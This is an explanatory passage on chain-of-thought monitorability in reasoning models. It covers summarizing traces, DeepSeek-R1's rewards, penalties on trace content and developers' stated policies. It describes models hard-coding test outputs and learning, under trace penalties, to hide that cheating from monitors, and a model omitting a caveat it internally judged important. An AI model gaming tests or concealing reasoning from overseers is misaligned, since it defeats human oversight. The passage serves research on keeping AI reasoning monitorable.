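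One failure is the leak of reasoning into the answer, described earlier. Another is that a clear answer may omit things that the trace contains. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), after models had answered, researchers asked them follow-up questions, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint. Reading the trace behind the follow-up answer gave a monitoring program more information than reading only that answer.

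Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports related cases in which the model represented a caveat as important but left it out of its response. Anthropic found them using a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common the problem is.

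### Summarizing the trace

A summary gives users a short, readable text while overseers keep the original trace. OpenAI has shown users summaries since its first reasoning model, o1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, users could nearly always read the whole trace, but when it was very long, a second copy of the model summarized everything beyond a certain point.

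Showing readers a summary of the trace requires extra computation, and the developer has to store both texts and decide who may see the raw trace. This design fails when the summary omits something the reader needed to know.

*DeepSeek-R1* prints the full prompt that DeepSeek used to turn traces into worked solutions. The prompt gives DeepSeek-V3 the question and the trace, and asks for a clear, well-formatted solution in the language of the question. DeepSeek-V3 must stay faithful to the trace, add no reasoning steps or conclusions, and not try to solve the question itself. It should show the key steps, be concise, and avoid phrases like "thought process".

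Suppose a shop raises an $80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. A model might write this trace:

> The price goes up 25% and then down 25%, so the changes cancel and the price is $80. No, the cut applies to the new price. 80 × 1.25 = 100, and 100 × 0.75 = 75. As a check, that is 5% below $80, which seems right. The price is $75.

A summary that follows DeepSeek's instructions might be:

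> Raising $80 by 25% gives $100. Cutting $100 by 25% gives $75. The final price is $75.

The summary reads well and adds nothing that isn't in the trace, but it leaves out a change of mind and an error ($75 is 6.25% below $80, not 5%). It keeps only two of the trace's five steps, which were the false start, the correction, the rise, the cut and the check. The prompt's ban on additions doesn't clearly cover omissions, and its request for concise key steps encourages them.

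Most users would prefer the summary. A student who had also assumed that the changes cancel might learn more from the trace. If the model had copied $75 from an answer key, a summary could leave that out too, and an overseer could miss something serious.

In *Magistral*, Mistral prompted the model to write a self-contained summary with "all the critical steps" it needed to reach its conclusion. But the rewards covered only format, correctness, length and language, so they did not penalize a summary for skipping a critical step.

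A developer who wants summaries to report the process should ask explicitly for abandoned approaches, errors and outside sources of information. They can test the summaries by inserting examples of these into traces and counting how many the summaries include.

### How DeepSeek-R1 divided its rewards

DeepSeek-R1 combines these designs, because its rewards applied to different parts of the output.

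| Reward | Text checked | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | final answer | reasoning |
| Language | trace | all |
| Helpfulness | text after the trace | 66,000 general requests |
| Safety | trace and the text after it | 12,000 safety questions |

A helpfulness reward that scores only the final text still affects the reasoning. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so a high score also reinforces the trace. Having a separate model write the summary avoids this, as long as the summary's score isn't used to train the model that reasons.

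The safety reward was the only one of the four that depended directly on the content of the trace. DeepSeek trained the reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe, and applied it to the whole output to catch harmful content in the reasoning as well as the answer. This makes sense when users can read the traces, because a refusal is little protection if the trace above it contains the dangerous instructions. However, a model can also raise such a score by leaving suspicious material out of its trace. DeepSeek limited this pressure by using preference-based rewards only at the end of training, but did not report whether those rewards made the traces less informative.

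### The case against rewarding content

OpenAI warned in 2025 that models can learn to hide their intentions if developers apply strong supervision directly to their traces. The models may keep misbehaving while their traces look acceptable.

For example, a model trained with GRPO might make four attempts at a coding problem that is too hard for it. Three attempts hard-code the expected outputs and pass the tests, and two of them mention doing so in the trace. The fourth is an honest attempt that fails. The developer then adds a penalty of 1 for any trace that mentions hard-coding.

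| Attempt | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes and mentions it | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Hard-codes and mentions it | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Hard-codes without mentioning it | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Honest attempt, fails | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces cheating, but most of it is visible. Adding the penalty makes training reinforce only the hidden cheating, three times as strongly as before. The penalty would do better on an easier problem where the fourth attempt was an honest success, but that attempt and the hidden cheating would each receive +1, so the penalty still would not favor honesty over concealment.

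*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that pressure to produce acceptable answers can spread to the traces, so training on answers alone doesn't fully protect the traces from that pressure.

### Whether a language rule is different

A language reward is much narrower than a penalty on content. An English trace that describes a plan to cheat gets the same language score as one that describes an honest plan, so the model gains nothing by hiding the plan. A length penalty is less neutral because leaving out any sentence reduces the penalty. A safety score for the trace can reward concealment directly. For any reward, a developer can ask whether the model could earn more by omitting something an overseer would want to know.

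Some rewards for content also pass this test. One is Anwar and colleagues' reward for traces that help to predict the output, because leaving out relevant information would usually have lowered that reward.

There is little evidence on language rules. DeepSeek compared training with and without a language reward, but measured consistency and accuracy, not whether a monitor could detect misbehavior. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose early in training with rewards for accuracy and format. This suggests that a rule about output format doesn't necessarily make traces less informative, but they didn't test a language rule.

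A language rule might also affect the trace indirectly, if a model that reasons poorly in the required language writes down less of its reasoning. The argument that language rules are safe therefore seems sound but largely untested. Running hint tests on two models that differ only in the language reward would be a fairly easy way to check it.

### What developers have said about their policies

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the ability to monitor traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Its authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since then, some of these companies have been more specific than others about how they train their models.

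OpenAI has made the broadest commitment. In December 2025, it described the trace as a private space where a model can think without being punished, which should in principle keep the trace informative. OpenAI examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability. In March 2026, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* referred to an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimization pressure directly to the traces of its frontier models. Taken literally, this rules out even a language reward like DeepSeek's. Earlier, OpenAI had said only that no direct training pressure had pushed GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning, which a developer could truthfully say while rewarding traces for their language or length.

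Anthropic said in October 2025 that parts of the training for some earlier models could in principle have penalized unwanted content in their reasoning, but that this wasn't true of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, both models were trained on some supervised examples containing earlier models' reasoning, so they could have picked up habits from it.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, some later models were accidentally trained with their traces exposed to the reward. A technical error caused this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research credits Anthropic with disclosing the errors and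 notes that the company's risk assessment did not depend heavily on readable traces.

Redwood suggests two ways to check whether the reward depends on the trace. The first is to inspect 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of all inputs wrongly contain a trace, the chance of seeing at least one is 99.98%, but if only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%. The second is to change the trace, leave the rest of the output as it was, and see whether the reward changes. A program can run this test on a very large number of episodes. The test would detect a reward that depends on the trace, but not training pressure on the answer that spreads to the trace. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this spread has affected Anthropic's models more than accidental exposure of traces to the reward function has.

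Google DeepMind has been less explicit, and as of autumn 2025 it had not said whether it trained on traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, does mention that the company's system cards now discuss monitorability, as do those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers of open-weight models have often disclosed more about both questions. DeepSeek and Mistral published their language rewards, justified them by the user's experience, and let users see the traces in full. When OpenAI wanted outside models with full traces for its tests, it used a small DeepSeek model, Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

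### Whether instructions can set the style

In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models rarely followed instructions about how to write their traces, so asking for a readable trace, though simpler than training a model to write one, may not work. The tests used more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark question with one instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain words or adding a given word to every sentence. The share of traces that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. The models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it.

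OpenAI welcomed this result, since a model that can't control its trace on request may also be unable to hide things from a monitor. But it is a problem for developers who want to set the trace's style by prompting. The instructions were rather artificial, though, and a request to explain each step clearly might work better. The language a trace is written in is also easier to control in some ways, since Qi and colleagues could usually keep a model in the requested language by writing the opening of its trace.

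Newer models may be better at following instructions about their traces. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 controlled its trace better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, and treated this as weak evidence that the model would be harder to monitor. The ability that would let a user choose the style of a trace could also help a model conceal its reasoning.

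Instructions about style work better when they are given to an ordinary chat model that writes examples for later training. For some general requests, DeepSeek had such a model write traces in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, without technical formatting, starting from what the user needed. People checked the traces before DeepSeek trained the reasoning model on them, so it learned the style from examples.

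### Choosing a design for three systems

Three questions settle most of the choice:

1. Will anyone use the traces as evidence of how the model behaved? If so, no reward should encourage the model to leave things out of them.
2. Will users read the traces? If not, a language reward may cost accuracy without helping them.
3. Do readers need to know how the model found the answer, or only why it is right? A worked solution is enough for the second purpose. The first requires the raw trace, or a summary that the developer has tested for omissions.

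The developer of **a tutoring system** should mainly train its answers. Students need a correct explanation at their level and in their own language, and they rarely need the model's full working. The developer should check the explanation for mistakes as well as clarity, because a judge may reward a fluent error. If students will also see the trace, a small bonus for keeping it in their language is reasonable for school mathematics, where Qi and colleagues found that changing the language usually reduced accuracy only slightly. For olympiad problems, the model should reason in its strongest language and explain the solution in the student's language. Summaries should keep instructive false starts, like the one about the $80 price.

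A competition solver must produce correct answers, formatted well enough for the verifier to find them. If the contest accepts only a number, only the developer has to read the trace, so a language reward is an unnecessary risk. If the contest requires written solutions, a separate model can write them from the traces. A checker should then assess the written solutions, since the judges will mark those.

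Developers of a system whose traces will be audited should keep every raw trace and give users a separate summary. Auditors can use the summary to navigate a long trace, but not as a substitute for it. Developers should filter harmful text out of what users see rather than penalize it during training, and should run Redwood's altered-trace test on every training task. A language reward is worth considering only if auditors still can't read mixed-language traces well enough after translation. Developers should not take supervised examples from models whose traces were rewarded for looking acceptable.

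OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation for each answer, but this may be worthwhile when someone has to audit the reasoning.
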